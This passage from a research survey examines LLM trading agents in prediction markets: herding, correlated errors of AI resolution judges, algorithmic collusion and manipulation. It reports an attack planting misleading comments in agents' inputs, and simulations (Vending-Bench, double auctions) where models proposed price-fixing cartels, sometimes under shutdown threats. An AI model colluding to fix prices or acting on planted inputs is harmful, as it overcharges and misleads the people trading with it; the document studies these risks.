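The researchers then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high. When the value jumped to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at about $92 to $96 and sell. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Gemini traded in the right direction 68% of the time, Haiku 54% and Sonnet 42%. With neutral comments, all three had always done so.

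Several features of the simulation made the damage worse than it would be in a live market. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the effect may have come from agents following instructions. Every agent read the same comments, and no trader had reliable information that contradicted them. Someone who planted such comments would be attacking the agents' inputs, but an honest mistake in a widely read article could have a similar effect.

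The closest parallel in live trading so far is the rush into one crypto token among the accounts that Barton and colleagues studied. That case was much more like Begin and colleagues' ten copies than like a market of competing models.

### Models that ignore the crowd

Language models seem less prone to herding than people, at least in one laboratory test. In an updated version of the Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader receives a private signal, white or blue, about whether an asset has become worth 100 or 0. The signal is right 70% of the time. The trader also sees the price and the earlier trades, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

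Hansen and Lee tested two Claude models, a Llama model and Amazon's Nova Pro, all now several generations old. In the simpler version of the experiment, the models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version where the asset's value might not have changed, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never followed the crowd against their own signals, while people did so in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second.

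Ignoring earlier traders was sometimes a mistake. In the second version, earlier trades often revealed more than the price did, and following them would have been profitable in about 37% of the models' decisions. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it should sell. But the earlier trades implied that the asset was worth 83 even with the bad signal.

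All four models missed every one of these opportunities. They therefore avoided herding but made the same error without copying anyone. When Hansen and Lee changed the instructions to include guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions.

The experiment also gave each trader its own signal, with errors independent of the other traders' errors. Traders who rely on their own information are independent only if that information differs. Agents that search the web for information about the same contract will probably find many of the same articles, and if each relies on what it finds, their trades may look just like herding.

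Other laboratory evidence suggests that models are steadier than people but less varied. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models mostly priced an asset near its true value in a setting where people tend to create bubbles. The models' final earnings were closer together than people's, which suggests that they used similar strategies. However, Ren and colleagues cite the Fin-Bias test, in which models copied analysts' ratings in their instructions. None of the studies in their survey applies standard measures of herding to agents trading live, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger in real markets.

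### Who corrects a shared error

Anyone who recognises a wrong price can profit from it. Suppose a group of agents in the earlier scoring-rule market buys 100 contracts for $62.01, pushing the price from 50 cents to 73, but the true chance is still 50%. The agents can expect to lose $12.01. A better-informed trader can then buy 100 contracts on the other answer for $37.99, which returns the price to 50 cents and earns an expected $12.01. On this view, shared errors mostly transfer money from the agents' owners to more careful traders, and the price is wrong only briefly.

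The argument is a good one for busy event markets. As earlier sections described, a small minority of traders seems to cause most of the movement in prices towards the outcome. The people on Metaculus were also much more accurate than Spiro's models, so at least some people could have profited from the models' mistakes. Correcting the price depends on traders who don't share the error, have enough money and expect to be paid for being right.

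Professional traders may not judge independently of AI models. If many of them check their judgement with the same few models, some will share a model's mistake or lose the confidence to bet against it. Spiro looked for this kind of influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. People's forecasts did move towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected given that they were also moving towards the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it covered unusually skilled forecasters soon after the launch.

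Limited money can also keep traders from correcting a shared error. A trader who thinks a contract is worth 95 cents can buy it at 85 and expect a return of about 12%. That is attractive if the contract resolves next week, but less so if the money is tied up for a year with a 5% chance of losing all of it. Shared errors are therefore likely to last longest in small markets and on distant events. A trader also has to outlast the agents, which may keep buying the other side as long as their model gives the same estimate.

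Finally, following the error may pay better than correcting it. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran markets in which six language-model agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 in each period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 60. The market price in each period is

(average forecast + 3)/1.05.

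The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so a shared forecast of a high price largely produces that price. The agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the price, whether or not the price was sensible.

Some of the 15 models kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, while others produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. In mixed markets, bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents ran bubble-prone models. The more advanced models often switched from forecasting the fundamental value to following the trend, because that had become the better forecast. They earned more than the less sophisticated agents, and the price became more volatile.

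Event contracts are less vulnerable to this. Their price can't exceed $1, and trading ends at resolution, when a buyer who was right collects the payout whatever other traders believe. Shortly before resolution, correcting the price is usually the better strategy. Months earlier, a trader who plans to sell next week may reasonably care more about what other agents will believe by then than about the eventual outcome.

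### When AI also decides the outcome

The correction argument assumes that resolution pays the traders who were right about the event. At Kalshi, staff check the outcome against the sources named in the contract, and a committee reviews unclear cases. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposed answers in UMA, Polymarket's resolution system, are disputed. UMA also has a language-model bot that gets about 90% of answers right and costs half a cent per answer.

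Kota tested whether several models could judge outcomes better than one. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each judged 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions, using the same set of up to ten web sources for each question. Each model matched Kalshi's decision 81% to 82% of the time. A majority vote matched it 82.9% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 83.4%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have matched about 91% of the time.

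The vote helped little because the judges' errors were correlated, at between 0.53 and 0.69, so three judges were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Part of this correlation comes from the design, since all three judges used the same sources and would miss any fact absent from them. Some questions were also harder than others, and a few of Kalshi's own decisions may have been debatable, which would also make the judges err together.

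When the judges discussed their answers, by reading one another's reasoning and voting again, accuracy fell to about 76%. Of the questions that both systems answered, only independent voting was right on 117 and only discussion was right on 37. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken judges persuading the others. Discussion thus added herding to the errors that the judges already shared.

Kota suggests letting the models settle a question only when all three agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. This would have settled 47% of the questions automatically with 97.87% accuracy, leaving about 12 wrong decisions in roughly 560. In those cases all three models made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to reveal it, and no person would have checked the decision before the money was paid.

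An AI judge could also share its mistakes with the traders. Suppose traders are betting on whether a company will release a product by 30 June, and on 29 June the company opens a waiting list, which doesn't count as a release under the contract's rules. If there is a 30% chance that the judge will treat it as one, a No contract is worth only 70 cents, even to a trader who is certain what the rules mean. That trader has no reason to pay more, so the price of Yes can stay at 30 cents although the correct answer is No. A trading agent that runs the same model as the judge may misread the rules in the same way, buy Yes and profit from its mistake.

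In such a market, the price would forecast the judge's decision instead of the event, and an agent could improve its results by imitating the judge. Kota didn't test trading agents, so it is unknown how often an agent and the judge would misread the same rule. A right to appeal to people, like the one on Polymarket, would help if someone noticed the mistake in time, but an agent checking resolutions with the same model as the judge would probably miss it.

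## Whether trading agents collude

Suppose two market makers supply nearly all the offers in a contract worth about 50 cents. Both bid 48 cents for Yes and ask 52, although competition would bring the quotes to 49.5 and 50.5. Trading with them therefore costs 1.5 cents more per contract than it would under competition. The makers may be colluding, but their quotes and profits can't prove it, because each might charge this spread without considering the other.

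Economists usually define collusion by how rivals would respond to a better offer. Members of a cartel hold back from competing so that they can share the profit a monopolist would earn. Any member could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest, so a cartel lasts only if the others would punish that, usually with a price war. In tacit collusion, the threat is unspoken. If one market maker could quote 48.1 and 51.9 without any reaction from the other, the wide spread isn't collusive, and it will probably last only until one of them tries it.

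### When undercutting pays

Even competitive makers need a spread to cover their losses to better-informed takers. Aldridge traces this idea to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Suppose 1 taker in 100 already knows the outcome and the rest buy or sell at random. Of every 100 Yes contracts a maker sells, one goes to someone who knows it will pay $1, and the other 99 are worth 50 cents each. The average is 50.5 cents, so the maker breaks even by asking 50.5 and, by the same reasoning, bidding 49.5. If 4 takers in 100 knew the outcome, the break-even quotes would be 48 and 52, so the suspicious quotes could be fully competitive.

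If only 1 taker in 100 knows the outcome, two makers who both quote 48 and 52 earn 1.5 cents per contract. If they split 2,000 contracts an hour, each earns $15 an hour. A maker who moves to 48.1 and 51.9 earns only 1.4 cents per contract but gets all the trade, for $28 an hour. If the other maker responds after an hour by quoting 49.5 and 50.5, at which nobody makes money, a price war of 52 minutes is enough to cancel the $13 gain. If the other maker is a program that responds within a second, undercutting gains less than half a cent. Fast trading agents could therefore sustain a cartel with very short price wars.

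Spreads can also widen together without collusion. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) models market makers who compete for trades and finds that, under common assumptions about the asset's value, their spreads grow in proportion to its volatility. All the makers in an interest-rate contract might therefore widen their quotes just before a rate announcement. A collusion test based on simultaneous widening has to control for volatility, which is hard to measure when nobody knows what the contract is worth.

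Some researchers define collusion more broadly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, though it notes recent arguments against equating the two. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can stay high without the threat of punishment for undercutting. If the first seller in a market uses a "no-swap-regret" algorithm, many natural strategies for a second seller lead to high prices. Such an algorithm could not, in hindsight, have gained by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. Customers pay too much with or without punishment, but the remedy differs. A new competitor can end an unenforced high price by undercutting it, whereas a cartel may drive that competitor out.

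### How informed traders could form a cartel

Traders with private information could also collude by trading on it less aggressively than they would if they competed. Research on this uses a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, an asset has a value *v*, measured relative to what the public expects. Informed traders learn *v* and place orders, while other people trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, *y*, and sets the price at *λy*, where *λ* is the price impact of one unit of orders. An informed trader who orders *x* earns (*v* − *λy*)*x*. A larger order buys more of an underpriced asset but also raises its price, so even a trader with no rivals limits the order's size.

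The trader's intensity, *β*, is the size of its order for each unit of value. Because the random orders average out to zero, a trader with intensity *β*₁ who faces a rival with intensity *β*₂ has an expected profit proportional to

*β*₁(1 − *λ*(*β*₁ + *β*₂)).

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives results for a standard two-trader market, where *λ* is about 0.47. In competition, each trader chooses the best intensity given the other's, and both trade at 0.71. Cartel members would each trade at 0.53 and earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. The table also shows what the paper's formulas imply if one member cheats.

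| Situation | First trader's intensity | Second trader's intensity | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| First trader cheats | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

A trader who cheats gains about 0.14 in one round. If the other trader responds by competing forever, the cheater loses 0.125 in every later round. The threat deters cheating as long as a trader values the next round's profit at 53% or more of this round's.

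This kind of cartel makes the price less accurate. In the model, the price moves on average two-thirds of the way from the public's estimate to the true value when insiders compete, but only halfway when they collude. If the public thinks a contract is worth 50 cents and two insiders know it is worth 80, the price would be about 70 cents if they compete and 65 if they collude. Collusion among market makers, by contrast, mainly makes trading more expensive.

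### Punishment and learning bias

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a similar model with Q-learners, which are simple learning programs. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating how much each action will earn in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the chosen action's estimate after seeing the profit. The Q-learners earned more than the competitive profit without agreement, communication or intent, and the researchers found two separate causes.

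One way the programs colluded was by punishing rivals that traded too aggressively. When random trading was low and many other investors paid little attention to information about the asset's value, the programs learned to treat an unusual price as a sign of such a rival and to trade more aggressively in response. This works best with little random trading, because an unusual price is then more likely to come from a rival than from chance.

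The other cause, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias, appeared under different conditions. A large order can lose money by chance if random buyers push up the price in the same round. The Q-learner then lowers its estimate for large orders and may stop placing them, so it gets no further results that could correct the estimate. This is less of a problem for small orders, because chance price changes affect their profit less. If every program drops its large orders this way, they all trade as cautiously as a cartel, although none would punish a rival for trading more aggressively.

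In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues attribute the harm to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". They found that the learning bias persisted even when prices were highly efficient, but punishment did not. Either could make prices less informative and the market less liquid.

By the enforcement definition, only the punishing programs colluded. The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) disputes even that. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, he argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper's abstract rules out. This is mostly a dispute about the word, because a trader pays the same cartel-sized spread whether or not the programs agreed to it, but it matters for whether competition law applies.

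### Forcing an agent to cheat

To test how a rival would respond to cheating, Tran and Yu copied markets while they were running. Each copy kept both agents' histories and notes, and used the same random numbers from then on. They forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one round, then let both versions continue. Any later difference in the rival's behaviour should be a response to the cheating. Suppose two firms both charge 1.81, and one is made to charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round, it has matched the cut in full, and if it still charges 1.81, it has ignored the cut.

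Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, even with the same random numbers. When the researchers copied a market and changed nothing, the models they ran on their own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, but OpenAI's models did so in only 23–45%. The results for OpenAI's models are less precise as a result, though the extra noise shouldn't favour either conclusion. The method did detect punishment by agents instructed to punish.

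They ran the test in Kyle's trading model and in a pricing game. In the pricing game, two firms repeatedly set prices, and a firm that charges more than the other loses some, but not all, of its customers. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, by reinforcement learning. The table summarises the main results.

| Agent | Market | Cartel-like outcome | Rival's response to cheating | Does cheating pay? |
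|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Trading | Yes | None | Yes |
| Q-learner | Pricing | Yes | A bigger cut | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with copies of itself | Trading | Yes | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with copies of itself | Pricing | No | None | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with a rival that copies its last price | Pricing | Yes | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained with a rival that undercuts | Pricing | In 7 of 9 runs | Usually an equal cut | No in 4 of 9 runs |
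| GPT-5.5, not trained on the game | Trading | No | None detected | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, not trained on the game | Pricing | In 2 of 8 sessions | An equal cut | Unclear |

In the trading market, Q-learners came 86% of the way from competition to the cartel's level of trading, but a rival never reacted to cheating. Q-learners that cared only about the current round restricted their trading even more, although they had no reason to fear later punishment. When the researchers also let the programs learn what their untried orders would have earned, the effect disappeared. These results strongly support over-pruning as the cause. With much less random trading, rivals responded a little to cheating, but it was still profitable, which is only weak evidence for Dou and colleagues' punishment mechanism.

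The trained language model reached a cartel's profit by learning to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. In a market with twice the usual amount of random trading, this rule happened to earn 1.15 times the competitive profit. The model placed the same orders when it had no rival.

Language models without this training also followed simple rules. Two copies of Qwen3-8B traded at an intensity of 0.80 when random trading was half the usual amount and 0.93 when it was double. The competitive intensities in those markets are 0.35 and 1.41. Because the model barely adjusted to the conditions, it looked extremely competitive in the first market and more restrained than a cartel in the second. Untrained models could see each other's orders in 24 tests, none of which detected punishment.

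### Learning to fear a price war

Two groups of agents with the same profits can behave very differently when someone cheats, and the pricing game shows why. Tran and Yu trained one version of Qwen3-0.6B against tit-for-tat, a program that charges whatever its rival charged in the previous round. Undercutting tit-for-tat soon leads to low prices for both, so the model learned to keep its price high, but it didn't learn to retaliate when a rival cut its price. When two copies of this model met, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither reacted to a 10% cut, so the firm that cut its price gained.

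Another version trained against a program that often undercut it, and learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this version also charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one copy cut its price by 10%, the other matched the cut in full and prices stayed low, so undercutting lost money. These copies did enforce a cartel, though their training had never rewarded them for cooperating with each other.

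The enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and in the runs tested with price cuts of different sizes, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No language model learned on its own to wage the much harsher price war that would have deterred the undercutting program, although it would have earned more by doing so. The model tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, too rarely to learn from it. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience. The trained language models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might discover it too, as might models trained for longer.

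The training results matter for event markets because a developer might train a market maker against simulated rivals. If a rival often undercuts it, the market maker could learn to match every cut, which the developer might reasonably consider a defence against aggressive competitors. If several operators then deploy the same program, they could form a cartel that none of them intended.

### Language models that set prices

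The best-known test of language models without such training is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. Garra (2026) describes its design in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, in 21 runs for each of two prompts. Every round, each agent saw the history of prices and its own sales, then wrote notes for its next decision. The agents could not send messages, and neither prompt mentioned collusion. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One also warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the other added that a lower price could increase sales.

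Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts. With the prompt that warned against undermining profitability, profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues also reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agents then charged more, which is good evidence that such notes can raise prices.

The same experiment provides weaker evidence that agents punished rivals for cutting prices. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to charge less after a rival had charged less. But a firm that cares only about its current profit does this too, because the rival's cut lowers the firm's most profitable price. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would respond to a cut with one 29–44% as large. They found the same statistical pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, when they told it to ignore future profits. The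 GPT-4 agents may therefore have feared a price war even though neither would have started one.

Tran and Yu tested nine kinds of prompted pricing agent, and only GPT-5.2 clearly punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Other models also wrote about price wars but did not retaliate in the tests, so an agent's written plans are a poor guide to whether it would enforce a cartel.

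Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same effect, but weaker. With the prompt that had produced the highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price and none above the monopoly price. A warning against collusion only partly reduced prices. Fining the agents in proportion to the harm they caused worked better, and adding a competitor that charged random prices worked best.

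Mixing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent high prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four providers in markets with four firms. When all four firms ran Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices often rose above the monopoly level. By this measure, markets with two models were sometimes more collusive than the average of the corresponding one-model markets and sometimes less. Only the market where each firm ran a different model had significantly lower profits than the average one-model market.

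The firms in Lee's markets showed some restraint in pricing but little sign of punishing undercuts. If all the firms charged the monopoly price of 2.05, one that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, while the others' would fall to 0.08. Gemini usually set the highest price, but once a market had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. Lee didn't force any firm to undercut the others, so it is unclear whether a larger cut would have caused a stronger response.

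Operators may also make coordination easier by letting software improve their prompts. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions shared by two competing agents. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each firm's profit was closer to the monopoly level, though their total profit did not change significantly. The new instructions favoured stable price differences between the firms. Two firms could come to share instructions like this if one vendor sold them both the same continually updated agent. Tian didn't test how either agent would respond to cheating.

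### Agents that can talk to one another

Language models readily propose price-fixing when they can send messages. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated metal auctions among five buyers and five sellers, all using GPT-4.1. Each lot was worth $100 to a buyer and $80 to a seller, and everyone could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In half of the 20 sessions, the sellers could message one another before making offers. This format is closer to an order book than the pricing games are.

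When sellers could message each other, their asking prices stayed above $90 and grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were above $90 only during the first ten rounds. The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlap. Sellers who could message each other made less total profit, $451 against $613, though these margins of error also overlap. The higher price and lower profit suggest that they lost many sales by asking too much.

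Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand, so differences between sessions are better evidence of collusion than a price above $90. A message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with thin margins raised prices more than messages between sellers did, to an average of $96.26. Warning sellers that a regulator was watching reduced the average to $86.24 in sessions without the threat, but made almost no difference in sessions with it.

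Agents can propose cooperation without enforcing it. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini sellers proposing minimum prices to their competitors. In one of Tran and Yu's tests, 79–84% of messages from Qwen3-8B traders proposed acting together. None threatened a trader who refused, and no agent responded when the researchers forced one to cheat.

The testing company Andon Labs has found more elaborate agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machines at one location and can email each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five later runs in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In separate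 business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

Agreements were easy to break. In a July 2026 run, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three competitors charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. If the three had been sharing customers equally and every customer then switched to the cheapest machine, charging one cent less would have nearly tripled Sol's profit. To sustain the agreement, the other two would have needed to make undercutting unprofitable.

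These simulations encouraged ruthless behaviour. In one test, agents were told that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year, according to instructions quoted in *Andon Labs*, a web profile of the company. Models may also have recognised that no real customers would pay the higher prices. The results show that some recent models will fix prices when they have a private channel and a strong incentive, but not how often agents would do so in a real market. An order book has no email system, but a trading agent with access to email or social media could still contact other operators' agents.

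### Conditions for collusion in event markets

Undercutting is easy to notice in event markets. A better quote appears in the order book at once, and on Polymarket the trade record shows the maker's wallet after someone accepts the quote. By contrast, traders in Kyle's model see only the total of all orders and can easily mistake chance for cheating. Tran and Yu told some agents to punish cheating but showed them only that total, and the agents raised false alarms.

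Repeated contact also makes collusion easier. Makers have little time to punish undercutting within a five-minute bitcoin contract, and none if it happens in the last seconds, but a new contract opens every five minutes and the same makers can retaliate there. Collusion would be harder in a one-off contract on an unusual event, because the makers might never meet again. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites Kalshi's formal programme for market makers. If a few firms supply offers in hundreds of contracts, they could punish undercutting in one contract by competing harder in another.

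Most Polymarket contracts have too many makers for the simple two-maker example to apply. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) measured concentration in 600 markets by squaring each wallet's share of the trade and adding the results, so ten wallets with equal shares would score 0.1. The median score was 0.031, equivalent to about 32 equal makers, and the most concentrated tenth of markets had the equivalent of about eight or fewer. One to three wallets dominated some thinly traded markets, where collusion is most likely. Concentration could be higher than measured in any of these markets, because one operator may run several wallets.

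With more makers, each has more to gain by undercutting and less to lose in a price war. In the opening example with two makers, a price war would cancel the gain from undercutting if it lasted about 0.9 times as long as the undercutting did. With four makers, it would have to last 2.7 times as long, and with 32 makers, about 29 times as long. That is still only half a minute if every maker responds within a second. Settling on a high price without talking would be harder for 32 makers than keeping up a price war for that long.

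Easy entry is probably the strongest protection against collusion. In the opening example, a newcomer who quoted 49 and 51 would take all the trade and earn $10 an hour, so the existing makers would have to deter newcomers, as well as each other, from undercutting. Entry is less effective where the market is too small for the profit to pay for the software, or where insider trading is so likely that newcomers are afraid to quote. Those are often the thin markets that have few makers.

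Market makers using anonymous wallets can still punish undercutting with a price war, because it hurts everyone quoting in the contract, whoever undercut first. But a maker can keep quoting 48 and 52 from a known wallet while undercutting from a new one, which would make it hard for a cartel to restore trust. Anonymity would also hide a monopolist who runs every wallet in what looks like a competitive market and so has no need to collude.

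The smallest allowed price step also affects the spread. If makers can quote only in whole cents, the narrowest possible spread around 50 cents is 49 to 51, twice the competitive spread in the example. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) summarizes simulations in which market makers settled on spreads above the competitive level. In one of them, this depended on the size of the price step. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), by contrast, one learning maker won trade from another by offering narrower spreads.

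### What live evidence would look like

No published study appears to have tested whether makers on Polymarket or Kalshi collude. The best live evidence about pricing software comes from other markets. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Lee, found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. This suggests the programs affected each other, though it doesn't show whether either would have punished a price cut.

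Polymarket's public trades are not enough to test directly for collusion. A researcher would also need every offer and cancellation, timed to a fraction of a second, and a stable label for each operator that linked all its wallets. The researcher could then look for occasions when one maker narrowed its spread for a reason unrelated to the contract, such as a software change, and check how the others responded. The comparison should include similar contracts at the same moment, so that a reaction to news or a change in volatility isn't mistaken for punishment of that maker.

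A venue could run a better test by departing from the prevailing quotes itself. Tran and Yu suggest comparing matched markets when a deployed agent can't be copied. Where market makers quote 48 and 52, the venue could quote 49 and 51 in a random half of the contracts and leave the rest alone. Ordinary competitors might match the new quotes or stop trading. A cartel would be more likely to quote at a loss until the venue withdrew, then return to 48 and 52.

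The venue's own profit would help interpret the result. If 1 taker in 100 knew the outcome, the venue would earn half a cent per contract by quoting 49 and 51, which would mean the original spread was wider than necessary. If 4 in 100 knew, the venue would lose a cent per contract at the same quotes, and the makers quoting 48 and 52 would only have been breaking even.

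## Manipulation of prices, settlements and the agents' information

Manipulation distorts something that other people rely on, whereas a cartel of market makers can overcharge takers without misleading anyone. An event contract offers a manipulator four targets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an airport's weather station records at least 30°C tomorrow, and Yes trades at 40 cents. A manipulator could target the price by buying Yes until it reaches 50 cents, so that onlookers think a hot day is more likely. They could inflate the apparent volume by passing contracts between their own wallets, which is called wash trading. They could manipulate the settlement, for example by buying Yes and then warming the thermometer. Finally, they could target other traders' information by publishing a false forecast of heat and selling Yes to those who believe it.

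As with shared errors, well-informed traders can profit by correcting a false price, whether a large purchase or a false forecast caused it. But if someone heats the thermometer whose reading settles a weather market, the traders who were right about the weather lose.

### Pushing the price

Politicians have bet on themselves to make their victory look more likely (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that such attempts can make prices more accurate. They add a manipulator to Kyle's model of informed and random traders. The manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know exactly.

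Suppose the other traders expect the manipulator to raise the price by 10 cents. They treat the price as 10 cents too high, so the expected push has no effect. If the actual push is 15 cents, the other 5 cents are an unpredictable error, much like the effect of random buying. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* therefore describes manipulators as essentially noise traders. They lose money to anyone who knows what the contract is worth, which gives more people a reason to find out.

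A simplified calculation shows how this can improve the price. In Kyle's model, *N* equally informed traders move the price *N*/(*N* + 1) of the way to the true value on average. If the value has standard deviation *σᵥ* and random trading has standard deviation *σᵤ*, each informed trader expects to earn

*σᵥσᵤ*/((*N* + 1)√*N*).

Suppose *σᵥ* is 20 cents and *σᵤ* is 1,000 contracts. One informed trader would earn $100, while two would earn $47 each. If the research costs $60, only one person will do it, and the price will move halfway to the true value. Now suppose a manipulator's unpredictable trades raise *σᵤ* to 1,800. Two informed traders would earn $85 each and three would earn $52 each, so two people will do the research. The price will then move two-thirds of the way, and its typical error will fall from 14 cents to about 12. All of the improvement comes from the second researcher.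 If only one person could do the research, that person would trade more, and the price would be just as accurate as before.

The argument therefore holds only if traders suspect manipulation, guess its average direction correctly, can learn the truth at a reasonable cost and have enough money to act on what they learn. The contract must also eventually pay according to a fact that the manipulator can't change. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the argument, assumed that traders are indifferent to risk.

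Laboratory evidence is divided. Hanson writes that two experiments confirmed the theory's predictions, but *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents experimental evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users bet with a play currency called mana. At the time, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone. Their purchases contained no information about the events, so in an efficient market their effect on prices should have disappeared.

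More than half of the distortion remained after 60 days. The gap between the Yes and No groups began at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Bots that look for mispriced contracts did a large part of the trading on Manifold, but they didn't remove the distortion, perhaps partly because traders took the new price as evidence about the event. Traders also had no particular reason to suspect a manipulator, so one condition of Hanson and Oprea's argument wasn't met.

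Pushes of this size are cheap. Manifold's automated market maker holds *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, sets the price of Yes at *n*/(*n* + *y*), and in the simplest case keeps the product of *n* and *y* constant. If the market maker holds 1,000 of each, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 mana and buys 201 Yes contracts. If the true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth 100.5 mana on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is about 5 mana, or 5 cents.

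The average market had only 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet, and prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the price change caused by the bet in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the others. They had reversed 47% on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where they could find a second estimate, and 23% on the rest. Chance could explain some of these differences.

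A follow-up used 110 Manifold markets that traded in a currency users could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again partly recovered, but a gap remained on all six days for which the researchers had complete data. They suspect a push of the same size could last longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more, but they haven't tested this.

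The harm to accuracy was small. If a price is correct, moving it by 5 points adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, and the distortion that remained after 60 days adds about 0.0008. But a small error could still matter if a program or an official acts whenever the price crosses 50%.

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) studied managers who could use a market price to make decisions. The managers made too little use of the price when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation also led them to make worse decisions, even when no one was manipulating the market.

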